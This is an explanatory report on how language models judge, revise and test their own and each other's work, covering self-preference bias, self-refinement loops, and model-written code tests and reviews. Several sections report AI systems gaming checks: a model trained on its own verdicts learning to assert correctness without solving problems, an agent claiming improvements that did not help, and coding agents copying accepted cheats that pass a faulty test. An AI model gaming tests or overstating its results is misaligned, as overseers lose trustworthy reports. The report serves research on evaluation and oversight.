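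The final version of the study, published in 2025, uses five models in both roles and adds film summaries. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed its data. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77% to 95% of cases, while people did so in 36%. For the older GPT-3.5's descriptions, the figures were 55% to 76% for models and 29% for people.

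The comparison with people makes this look like a bias, because it suggests that the machine-written advertisements were not simply better. It is not conclusive, because the human judges were a small group of research assistants rather than customers, and a model may value a complete list of features that a person finds tedious. The case is weaker for abstracts of research papers. In the first version of the study, people also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, by 167 choices to 88, while seven of the eight models chose them in 70% to 82% of cases. Laurito and colleagues therefore considered the evidence of bias on papers inconclusive.

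Żatuchin reanalysed the data to test whether each model also preferred its own text to that of other models. After adjusting for the general appeal of each writer's text and each judge's general preference for model-written text, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). The analysis would almost certainly have detected a true advantage of 5 points. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not favour each other either, though one pair of related models is weak evidence about model families in general. Żatuchin owns a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and the result is relevant to its business, but the analysis uses the original researchers' public data.

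The absence of an own-model effect here may come from the task, since every description was based on the same facts. Żatuchin contrasts this result with an experiment by Tan and others, in which models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one written by a model. The models' preference for their own passages was 14.8 points stronger than for other models' passages, but the estimate is very uncertain because only four models were tested. A passage that a model wrote to answer a question contains the answer it would give on its own, so a preference for that passage may be agreement with the content. An advertisement written from a given list of features leaves little room for such agreement.

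A shared preference for machine-written text cancels out when all the candidates are models, because each of them benefits. It matters when a person's work competes with a model's, and using a judge from another company would not prevent the bias.

### What an approval from another company's model is worth

Suppose a generator writes 100 programs, 20 of them faulty, and any judge passes 76 of the 80 sound ones. A judge that also passes 12 of the faulty programs approves 88, of which 14% are faulty. If a judge from another company passes 8 faulty programs, the share drops to 10%, and if it passes only 2, the share is under 3%. The value of an approval depends on how often that judge passes that generator's faulty programs, and the judge's company is a poor guide to that rate.

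If the judge comes from a different model family, a developer can rule out that it approved the work because it had written the work itself. Favour toward a related model is also less likely, unless one of the models learned from the other's output. But the approval is still weak evidence that the work is free of faults that models in general tend to miss. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that the output of all 12 of their models had failed, so every approval was a mistake. Their five judges from different families agreed on which of these failures to pass more often than chance would predict. Agreement was 0.31 for writing instructions and 0.15 for programs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

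A developer can measure how often the judge approves the generator's faulty programs by giving it some that have already failed a test. If the judge passes 20 of 50, its approval of the next program deserves little weight, whichever company built the judge.

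## Loops in which a model writes, reviews and rewrites

A judge that passes 20 of 50 faulty programs does limited harm if the process ends with its verdict. It can do more harm when the verdict goes back to the generator, as at OpenAI, where Codex revises its code until every agent reviewer approves. In self-refinement, the same model is both generator and judge. In both cases, the generator revises whatever the judge flags, so it doesn't address errors the judge misses, and it keeps changes that win approval without improving the work.

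### A loop in numbers

Suppose a draft contains 20 errors. The judge detects 16 and misses the other 4 because it would have made those mistakes itself. Each rewrite fixes half of the errors the judge detects and adds 2 new ones that it misses. The judge scores each draft by subtracting one point from 100 for every error it detects.

| Rewrites | Errors the judge sees | Errors it misses | Judge's score | True score |
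|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 | 84 | 80 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 92 | 86 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 96 | 88 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 98 | 88 |
| 4 | 1 | 12 | 99 | 87 |

The first two rewrites improve the draft, the third makes it no better, and the fourth makes it worse, but the judge's score rises every time. A rewrite helps only if it removes more errors than it adds, and each round can remove only half as many as the one before. Real rewrites also add errors that the judge can detect, but later rounds remove most of those, so the errors that accumulate are the ones it misses. The judge misses 4 of the 20 errors in the original draft and 12 of the 13 that are present after four rewrites.

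These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how many new errors the generator adds when it rewrites. If it added none, the true score would rise to 95.

### Two studies from 2024

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran six models through up to ten rounds of self-refinement. The models translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, wrote texts that had to include about 30 given concepts, and solved maths problems. In each round, a model criticised its latest version, rewrote it, and kept the new version only if it scored that version higher than the old one. The researchers defined self-bias as the model's score minus the true score, averaged over all items.

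A perfect translation scored 0. Each minor error cost 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. One of the Yoruba sentences is about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. GPT-4 translated it the wrong way round, as rats that had developed diabetes, and then rewrote it twice:

| Version | GPT-4's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| First translation | −11 | −11 |
| First rewrite | −10 | −12 |
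| Second rewrite | 0 | −11 |

The rewrites mainly replaced words and phrases with synonyms. "At this point" became "Currently" and then "Presently", but the text still said that the rats developed diabetes. GPT-4 found no errors after the second rewrite.

The same thing happened across a sample of 50 Yoruba sentences, which a graduate student scored before and after ten rounds. Self-bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Google's Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. By the student's scores, none of the three models had measurably improved its translations, although the translations scored higher on an automatic measure of fluency. Xu and colleagues had no human scores for most of the other translations and instead compared them automatically with a reference translation.

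The loop worked better where errors were easy to spot. The share of GPT-3.5's texts that included all the required concepts rose from about 2% at first to about 20% by the fifth round, though the model's own estimate of this share rose faster.

Selection, as well as favouritism, could explain the rising scores. If a loop keeps only higher-scoring versions, the recorded score can never fall, and if the scores contain random error, the loop tends to keep versions that the model happened to overrate. Xu and colleagues saw a similar effect without rewriting. LLaMA2-7B overrated its translations by 8.75 points when it wrote one per sentence, and by 20.9 points when it wrote 32 and picked the one it scored highest.

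Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, show how much selection can inflate scores even when answers are graded against a key. Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for a task, and the loop adopted the best of four rewrites if it scored higher than the current instructions on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions in the set, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256, the gap was only 1 to 5 points. After the first round, at most 39% of the proposed rewrites were real improvements. The self-bias that Xu and colleagues measured therefore probably includes some luck. Having each model score its final versions again in a new session would have shown how much.

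#### Essays and shared histories

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, used human ratings throughout. They put 23 college application essays written by students through five rounds in which a model scored each essay from 1 to 10, criticised it and rewrote it. GPT-3.5 did both the reviewing and the rewriting in one set of runs, and GPT-4 did both in another. The 23 human annotators, who had humanities degrees or taught humanities, rated the essays by the same criteria as the model. Three annotators rated each essay, and none saw two versions of the same essay.

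GPT-3.5's scores rose and stayed high, while the human ratings fell towards the end. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. When GPT-3.5 judged one essay at a time, without the preceding conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ratings. Something about taking part in the loop therefore distorted its scores. Khullar and colleagues similarly found that models rate their own work less leniently in a new conversation.

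Pan and colleagues also varied whether the writer and the judge saw one or three earlier rounds. The judge's scores clearly diverged from human ratings when the writer and judge saw the same history. When their histories differed, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though one of them saw more text. The researchers suspect that two copies of a model with the same history misread the criteria in the same way. But each arrangement had only 23 essays, so a real gap could easily fail to reach significance, and the experiment needs repeating with more essays.

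GPT-4's scores were also higher than the human ratings, but by less, and people rated its later essays more highly.

### Stronger models

More recent models do improve their translations by revising them, though mostly in style. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5.2, translate literary texts and revise their translations up to four times. A Claude model that did none of the translating scored the results from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 started at 90.0 and gained up to 2.6 points, while the older Qwen2.5-72B started at 72.7 and gained up to 7.6.

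When people compared the translations directly for fluency, they preferred the revised version 98% of the time, but they were divided over which version was more accurate. DeepSeek-V3's revisions raised its fluency score by 2.6 points and lowered its accuracy score by 0.2. Even when the prompt told it to focus on accuracy, its accuracy score rose by only 1.0 point. Tan and colleagues conclude that models move a text towards the style they prefer instead of finding and fixing errors. A model can easily notice a clumsy sentence, but when it revises a translation, it may misread the original the same way it did the first time. The quality of the final translation also depended on how strong the revising model was.

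A judge's criticism can raise scores more than a plain instruction to improve the draft. Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Patenting*, had GPT-5.6 Sol draft patent applications for nine inventions and revise them over four rounds. In its fastest mode, a model judge's average score for the drafts rose from 5.43 to 6.71 out of 10 when the drafting model received the judge's report, and to 6.33 when it was only told to improve the draft.

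But the scores came from the same judge that wrote the reports. A patent attorney who rated 22 drafts scored them 1.85 points lower on average than the judge did. The attorney's and judge's scores had a correlation of 0.83 for the quality of the figures but only 0.10 for the strength of the legal claims. The extra 0.38 points from the reports may therefore reflect the judge's preferences rather than patent quality, and Koike-Akino and colleagues do not claim that an attorney would see the same improvement. Revision can also raise the scores that model reviewers give to research papers, according to *LLM-REVal* (2025).

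#### Looking again without help

In 2023, Huang and others reported that language models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim by comparing models with people. The models and the people answered a question, then saw an earlier answer and could change it, but received no new information.

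On 709 maths questions with four options, the human participants' accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0% on their second attempt. None of the five main models gained more than 0.5 percentage points, and two lost 1.4. In another task, the people and models guessed a reviewer's score out of ten from the text of a film review. The people's mean squared error fell by 18%, while every model's rose by between 5% and 29%. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, did not reliably improve on their second attempt either.

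Tao and colleagues argue that a second look can't reduce a model's uncertainty without outside information. That can't be the whole explanation, because the people improved and had no outside information either. Perhaps the people made a new effort to answer the question, while the models mostly produced another answer of the same kind.

A wrong draft can also mislead a model that has been told the draft is wrong. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models hard problems along with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check the solutions before writing their own. On one set of competition problems, gpt-oss-20B solved 51.9% without a draft and 17.5% after reading one wrong solution. GPT-5's result on that set barely changed, but on another set it fell from 91.1% to 84.8%. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their performance on most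 tests. In an arithmetic puzzle, their new attempts also resembled the wrong solution in structure.

When gpt-oss-20B refined its own answers over several rounds, its accuracy gradually fell, whereas taking the majority answer from several independent attempts raised it. For a model this easily misled, starting again works better than rewriting the draft, even if the judge correctly rejects it. The strongest models in the study lost much less accuracy.

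### When the verdict becomes the reward

Loops of this kind also occur in training, where the judge's verdict is the reward. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small Qwen model on school maths without an answer key. After each solution, they used the model itself as the judge and prompted it with "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".

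At first this worked about as well as training with the answer key, and accuracy rose from roughly 30% to over 90%. When the researchers kept training far beyond that point, the reward continued to rise but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and to state that logic allowed no other. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly.

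Averaging the verdicts of four judges built on different base models did not prevent the collapse. Giving the judge the correct answers to 10% of the problems prevented it, and when the judge had the answers to only 1%, accuracy declined only slightly.

The logarithm may help to explain why so few answers were enough. Persuading the judge to raise its probability of "Yes" from 90% to 99% adds only about 0.1 to the reward. But if the judge has the correct answer and gives "Yes" a probability of one in 10,000 for a wrong solution, the reward is about −9. The experiment used small models and one set of maths problems, so the share of answers needed elsewhere could be quite different.

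In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found a similar failure without the early improvement. A Qwen model wrote several answers to each maths problem, judged them, and was then trained to prefer the kind it had accepted. Zhou stopped the model from reasoning at length when it wrote its answers, which kept its accuracy at about 20%. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed the same, so by the end at least 74% of its answers were wrong but accepted.

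If a is the share of answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers it rejects, then

acceptance rate − a = (1 − a) × f − a × m

The gap between a generator's rating and its actual accuracy, a, can't exceed 1 − a, so one that is right 88% of the time can be overrated by at most 12 points. When Zhou let the model reason, its accuracy before this training was between 76% and 88%, and the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. The risk of a large gap is greatest for work that the generator usually gets wrong.

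The errors also became more convincing to other models. A panel of three judges from different model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, passed 44% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. When Zhou used the answer key as the reward, the gap did not grow, so training on the judge's verdicts caused the problem.

Zhou found that a stricter version of the method Zheng and colleagues had tried with GPT-4 helped. The judge had to write down its own answer before it could compare it with the generator's. It then accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt told it to recompute the result. However, this judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself. On programming problems, the same method made a much smaller judge worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

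### Approval that spreads a fault to other agents

A fault can also spread from one generator to another if they share a record of accepted work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with one wrong test that correct code would fail. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to satisfy a test and to report any task they could not complete.

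When agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the team's record, and 4% among those that saw a record of only honest work. An automatic check had marked the cheat as accepted because the cheat passed the tests. A faulty test can approve bad work as readily as a poor judge can, even though test results are normally treated as ground truth.

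Copying fell only from 96% to 68% when a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Vaid then had a model review the submissions in place of the automatic check. It approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats also cheated. The rejected code was still there to copy, much like the wrong drafts in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Agents copied a cheat in all 84 cases when it appeared as a teammate's, but in only 72 of 84 when it appeared as their own earlier attempt, so attachment to their own work doesn't explain the copying.

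Warnings worked best before a cheat was approved. After an honest agent had pointed out the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% if it was marked as accepted. Handing the work to a new agent also helped. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate of cheating was 39%.

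Not every model copied the cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the results do not show how often models copy cheats in ordinary work.

### When a loop improves the work

Models can often repair an error once something outside the loop has found it. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the sentence about the mice again, this time with feedback from another model that had seen a reference translation. The feedback gave the location, type and severity of each error but no corrections. The human score rose from −11 to −2 after the first rewrite and to −1 after the second. GPT-4 had already been able to produce a nearly correct translation, but had not recognised its mistake. This is a best case, because people who need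 a translation rarely have a reference translation already.

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested a more practical kind of outside feedback in a small pilot. An agent edited a web page to get more sign-ups from simulated visitors. It claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56% of them the change made no difference or reduced sign-ups. The loop ran under three different rules for keeping a change, three times each, starting from an average of 33 sign-ups:

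| Basis for keeping a change | Accepted changes that did not help | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 56% | 77 |
| A stronger model's reading of the page | 44% | 87 |
| Measured sign-ups | 0% (by definition) | 113 |

All three loops improved the page, because the first changes were obvious. In one run under the agent's own rule, sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 in three rounds and then fell to 91 over the next three, much as the true score did in the invented loop.

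The stronger model couldn't tell from the page what visitors would do. Leniency alone doesn't explain its errors, since it also rejected 38% of the real improvements. When the goal was instead a checklist it could verify on the page, it accepted no useless changes. The simulated visitors followed a formula that no reader of the page could have known, so the main test strongly favoured measurement.

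The measurements helped because they let the loop keep the right changes, even when the agent got no detailed feedback. The final average was 110 sign-ups when the agent learned only whether each change had passed, almost the same as when it also saw the numbers.

Even so, a measurement can miss problems that a reader would notice. One change removed the email confirmation step, which raised the number of sign-ups and so counted as an improvement. The stronger model had rejected that change because the extra sign-ups would be unverified.

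## Reviewing and testing software written by models

Software is easier to check than an essay or a patent application because anyone can run it and see what it does. But someone still has to decide what it should do, and when a model makes that decision, its tests can contain the same mistake as its code. Engineers ran into a similar problem decades before language models, when they had several people write the same program, hoping each would make different mistakes.

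### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, separate teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. All the versions then run on each input, and the system uses the majority's output. Suppose three versions each fail on 1 input in 1,000. If they fail independently, at least two will fail on about 3 inputs in a million. But if a tenth of each version's failures occur on inputs where all three fail, the vote will fail on a little over 100 inputs in a million.

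Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of independence in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The decision depends on 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a reference program.

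Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For instance, some students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them. The points are in line if that angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but at least two students checked for only one of these. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. The students' backgrounds did not explain the overlap, since in a preliminary analysis every shared fault involved programs from both universities.

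One explanation Knight and Leveson suggested is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Their calculation can't separate this from other causes, because it gives every input the same chance of causing a failure. They did not blame the specification, which they had refined after an earlier experiment.

The result weakened the safety argument for N-version programming without refuting it. Knight and Leveson concluded that an N-version system may be less reliable than the theory predicts, and advised against relying on one where lives are at stake until there was more evidence. The Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Some supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler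 and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs.

Cost was another obstacle to N-version programming, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that interest has revived now that language models can write extra versions cheaply.

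### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to 23 models running in five agent systems, including Claude Code and Codex. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests, and 27 of those 48 made no errors on a million further inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

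Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake in geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5) fit inside a circle of radius 2, but the circle through all three has a radius of 4.25. A program with this fault will wrongly report that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 3.

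The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs by models from different companies. In 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. However, one program accounted for more than half of all failures, and leaving it out would reduce the single-program average to about 173. Of the possible trios, 68% failed on no inputs, compared with 56% of single programs. The other trios failed on about 416 inputs on average, and none failed on more than 419. Voting thus removed errors that occurred in only one program but did little when two of the three contained the common mistake.

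The same pattern appears across many specifications. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. They put the average reliability of a single remaining program at 0.88, where 1 is perfect, and that of a majority vote of five at 0.91. Voting achieved 44% of the gain it would have if the programs had failed independently, and 24% when all five programs came from one model. Asking the models to reason step by step or to find an unconventional solution barely changed which tests their programs failed.

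These percentages probably exaggerate the dependence, because the calculation treats all tests as equally hard. But choosing a good model mattered more than combining several. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B alone had a reliability of 0.98, while the best combination of two models reached 0.97.

### Code and tests from one misreading

A model that tests its own code in effect writes a second version of the specification, and it can misread a requirement the same way both times. Suppose an online shop asks for a function that lists "each product a customer has viewed, once, in order". The shop means the order in which the customer viewed them. The model takes it to mean the order of the product numbers, writes code that sorts them, and then writes two tests:

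| Products viewed | What the shop wants | What the code returns | Result required by the model's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 3, 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1, 2, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

The code passes both tests. The second would pass under either reading, so it cannot detect the mistake. The first is harmful because it will fail if a developer later corrects the code. A reviewer who sees only the code and the tests will find that they match.

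*Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) uses a similarly ambiguous description, which fits both a program that keeps values in order of first appearance and one that sorts them. Examples can show which program is meant, but here the shop would have to provide them.

Models also skip parts of clear requirements. In a case from *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a model had to make default values work in both named and anonymous functions. It wrote code and tests only for anonymous functions, and its code failed hidden tests of named ones. After further training in which the model could not see the tests that determined its reward, it began with the named example from the specification and then tried other variants.

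Such gaps can affect training too. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a model-written test that covered only one of the two places it needed to, so a faulty patch passed the check used to set the reward.

### How often model-written tests confirm a fault

A test can also repeat an error if the model takes the expected result from the code instead of the requirement. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) examined 24 Java projects and found that model-written tests mainly captured what the code did, not what it should do. They still had more potential to detect faults than tests from EvoSuite, an older automatic tool.

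Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this protects a fault. They took 145 real pull requests from three widely used Python projects and introduced small faults, such as a reversed comparison. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that some test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then saw the code before the pull request and the faulty code after it, and wrote a test for the changed lines. The researchers ran each test on the faulty code and on the correct version:

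| Result of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on faulty code, fails on correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails on faulty code, passes on correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The tests in the first row require the faulty behavior, and they were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that reveal the fault. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call produced an error, and the model wrote a test that required that error.

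Favouritism is an unlikely cause, because the model had written neither the original code nor the fault. It treated the existing code as the specification. The usual procedure for generating such tests makes this worse because it keeps only tests that the current code passes, so tests that reveal a fault are thrown away or rewritten. Of the tests it would keep, 11% to 29% treat the faulty behaviour as correct, depending on the project.

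Between 83% and 91% of these tests still confirmed their fault at the end of the project history that Charoosaei and colleagues studied, and most of the others dropped out only because someone had rewritten the faulty code. The faults were artificial, so the exact rates may not carry over to ordinary bugs. A stronger model might also detect more of the faults.

#### Writing the tests without seeing the code

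An obvious remedy is to have the model write tests from the specification alone. That prevents it from copying the code's behaviour, but it may still misread the specification. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports how such tests treated a correct program written by people and incorrect programs written by the same model:

| Model that wrote the tests | Correct human program did not pass | Model's own wrong programs failed |
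|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 | 70% | 51% |
| Kimi K3 | 65% | 69% |
| GLM-5.2 | 58% | 84% |

Good tests would almost never reject the correct program (first column) and would almost always reject the model's own wrong ones (second column). Fable 5's tests rejected the correct program more than three times as often as the model's wrong ones. One would expect this if the model misread a request the same way when writing the tests as when writing the code. But Fable 5 produced wrong programs for only seven of the code repositories, so the true rejection rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 29%, rather than the 13% measured. Its few wrong programs may also contain subtler faults. And a correct program can fail a test that requires a detail the request left open.

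How much the tester knows about the requirement also matters. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) compared a tester given only a short request and an instruction to cover unusual cases with one that received the specification as a list of rules and wrote a test for each. Separate human-written tests, hidden from the models, checked whether the repaired code was correct. Most of the benefit came from having the specification, and breaking it into rules added only a little.

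### Four ways to make a review independent

If a model's own tests can repeat its mistakes, a developer may want a separate review. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) distinguishes four ways to make a review separate. In a fresh-context review, the reviewer does not see the conversation that produced the work. In a single-pass review, it has no memory of an earlier review of the same work. The reviewer can also have a role that does not make it subordinate to the generator, or it can be a different model.

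Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. The same model then planted five errors in each in separate sessions, 150 in total. They included false facts, contradictions and missing functions. Ten kinds of review, with 90 sessions each, made up the 900 sessions of the experiment. These are eight of the ten:

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Reports that matched a planted error | F1 |
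|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1 |
| Generator, second pass in that conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7 |
| Generator, new session as a sub-agent | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8 |
| Generator, fresh context | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.4, without the original request | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8 |
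| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0 |

F1 combines the other two columns into one score, which is high only if both are high. No reviewer scored significantly higher than fresh-context review by the generator, and only the second pass scored significantly lower. Song had earlier reported that a second round increased false alarms by 62% without finding more errors. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it included a warning that something might have been missed and an instruction to concentrate on parts the model had not mentioned before.

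The outside model also had to be a good reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the three outside models, found fewer errors than the generator did when it reviewed its own work in a fresh context.

#### Two reviews instead of one

Song mainly compares pairs of reviews, counting an error as found if either review reports it. The minority veto that Jain and colleagues used required several objections. Two fresh-context reviews by the generator found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%). Replacing one of these with a review by GPT-5.4 raised the total to 85 (56.7%), a significant improvement.

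But GPT-5.4 alone found more errors than the generator alone, so the improvement could come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from the two models making different errors. Comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews is a better test. On the 29 pieces of work for which every session succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. The difference of 4.1 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so the experiment doesn't show that mixing models is better than using the stronger one twice.

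The two models also tended to miss the same errors. Of the 150 errors, the generator found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Both models missed 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were independent, a correlation (φ) of about 0.31. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found by at least one reviewer only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

For code alone, the generator in a fresh context had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 with the original request (40.7 versus 37.2), mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. For tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored much higher (42.1 versus 24.5). Song did not test these differences for significance, and each is based on ten pieces of work.

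#### How far to trust the numbers

The generator's own reviews are the weakest part of the data. Song has no raw model output for these 360 sessions, only files into which another session had copied the results. In one run of 30 same-conversation reviews, 92% of the reported findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. Song excluded that run, along with 14 failed sessions by outside models, and describes the remaining records of the generator's reviews as unverified.

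The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4. A program matched each report to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 fresh-context reviews in the main comparison were in English. That comparison also used one of the best runs. Across all runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, while pairs of fresh-context reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. When Song repeated the comparison with published reviews from another test, the mixed pair had no detectable advantage.

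The planted errors may instead have made the experiment understate the value of an outside model. The generator inserted them on request, so they are not necessarily mistakes it would make by accident, and it may find them more easily than its own real mistakes. This could also be why a fresh context raised F1 by only 1.5 points, whereas Khullar and colleagues found that GPT-5 rated its own faulty patches more leniently in the conversation where it wrote them. Song's fresh-context reviewer also lacked the original request, so that comparison changes two things at once.

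### Specialised checks

Another way to make two reviews differ is to have them look for different things. Two general reviewers that each catch 40 of 100 bugs will catch 64 between them if they are independent, and fewer if they tend to notice the same bugs. If each reviewer instead specializes in a different kind of bug and still catches 40, they will catch 80 between them.

*Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (Rajan, 2025) reports correlations between 0.05 and 0.25 among four "agents" that check code for correctness, security, performance and style. These agents are fixed rules that search code for certain patterns, not language models. Their correlations are lower than those measured among general-purpose judges, but they can't show how independent four specialised model reviewers would be.

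Combining the four checks also did not improve on the correctness check alone, despite the low correlations. On 29 samples, 24 of them faulty, the correctness check caught 19 bugs, the security check caught one, and the other two caught none. All four together caught 18, because the combined system used a different rule for rejecting code. Rajan reports that four agents were 39.7 percentage points more accurate than one, but the single-agent figure is an average that includes the three weak checks. The correctness check alone was right on 75.9% of the samples and the full system on 72.4%. In the main test of 99 samples, the full system caught 54 of 71 faulty programs but also flagged 14 of 28 correct ones.

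The correlations compare the agents' scores across all samples, faulty and correct. It is more useful for a reviewer to know whether two checks miss the same bugs, because a check that rarely reports anything can have a low correlation with another check and still contribute nothing.

There are still good reasons to expect model reviewers with specialised prompts to overlap less. A general prompt leaves the model to choose what to look at, and it will probably choose the same conspicuous problems each time. A prompt about security makes it trace where user input goes, even if the code looks tidy. In a small audit of two C libraries, Song had three models each review the code as an attacker, a defender and a designer. On average, 23% of the combined findings appeared in both reviews when one model took two different perspectives, compared with 15% when two models took the same perspective.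 Nobody checked whether the findings were real bugs, and false alarms can lower the overlap as easily as real discoveries.

A specialist can also share a misreading outside its speciality. The shop's sorting function is secure, fast and neatly written, so three of Rajan's four kinds of check should find nothing wrong with it.

### Another company's reviewer, test runs and proofs

Developers can already use the combination of models that did best in Song's experiment. OpenAI's codex-plugin-cc plugin lets a developer working in Anthropic's Claude Code have Codex review code or take over a task. Song cites the plugin as a sign that everyday tools now let one company's model review another's work, and ran GPT-5.4 through the same Codex agent in the experiment. The results support using such a reviewer for a second opinion, but the two models together still missed 43% of the planted errors.

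Running the program adds evidence that doesn't come from a model's reading of the code. A crash or an endless loop is a failure whatever the requirement is. To detect most other faults, the developer needs an expected result to compare with the program's output, and that result is only as reliable as its source. An example from the shop would immediately expose the fault in the sorting function, which passes the model's own tests.

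Without known correct results, a developer can run two separately written programs on the same inputs and compare their outputs. If a second model's program keeps the products in order of viewing, the two programs will give different results for the input 3, 1, 3, 2. The developer can then see that the models read the request differently and ask the shop which reading is right. Agreement is weaker evidence because both programs can contain the same error. Many of the missile programs written by different companies' models would have agreed on the wrong circle.

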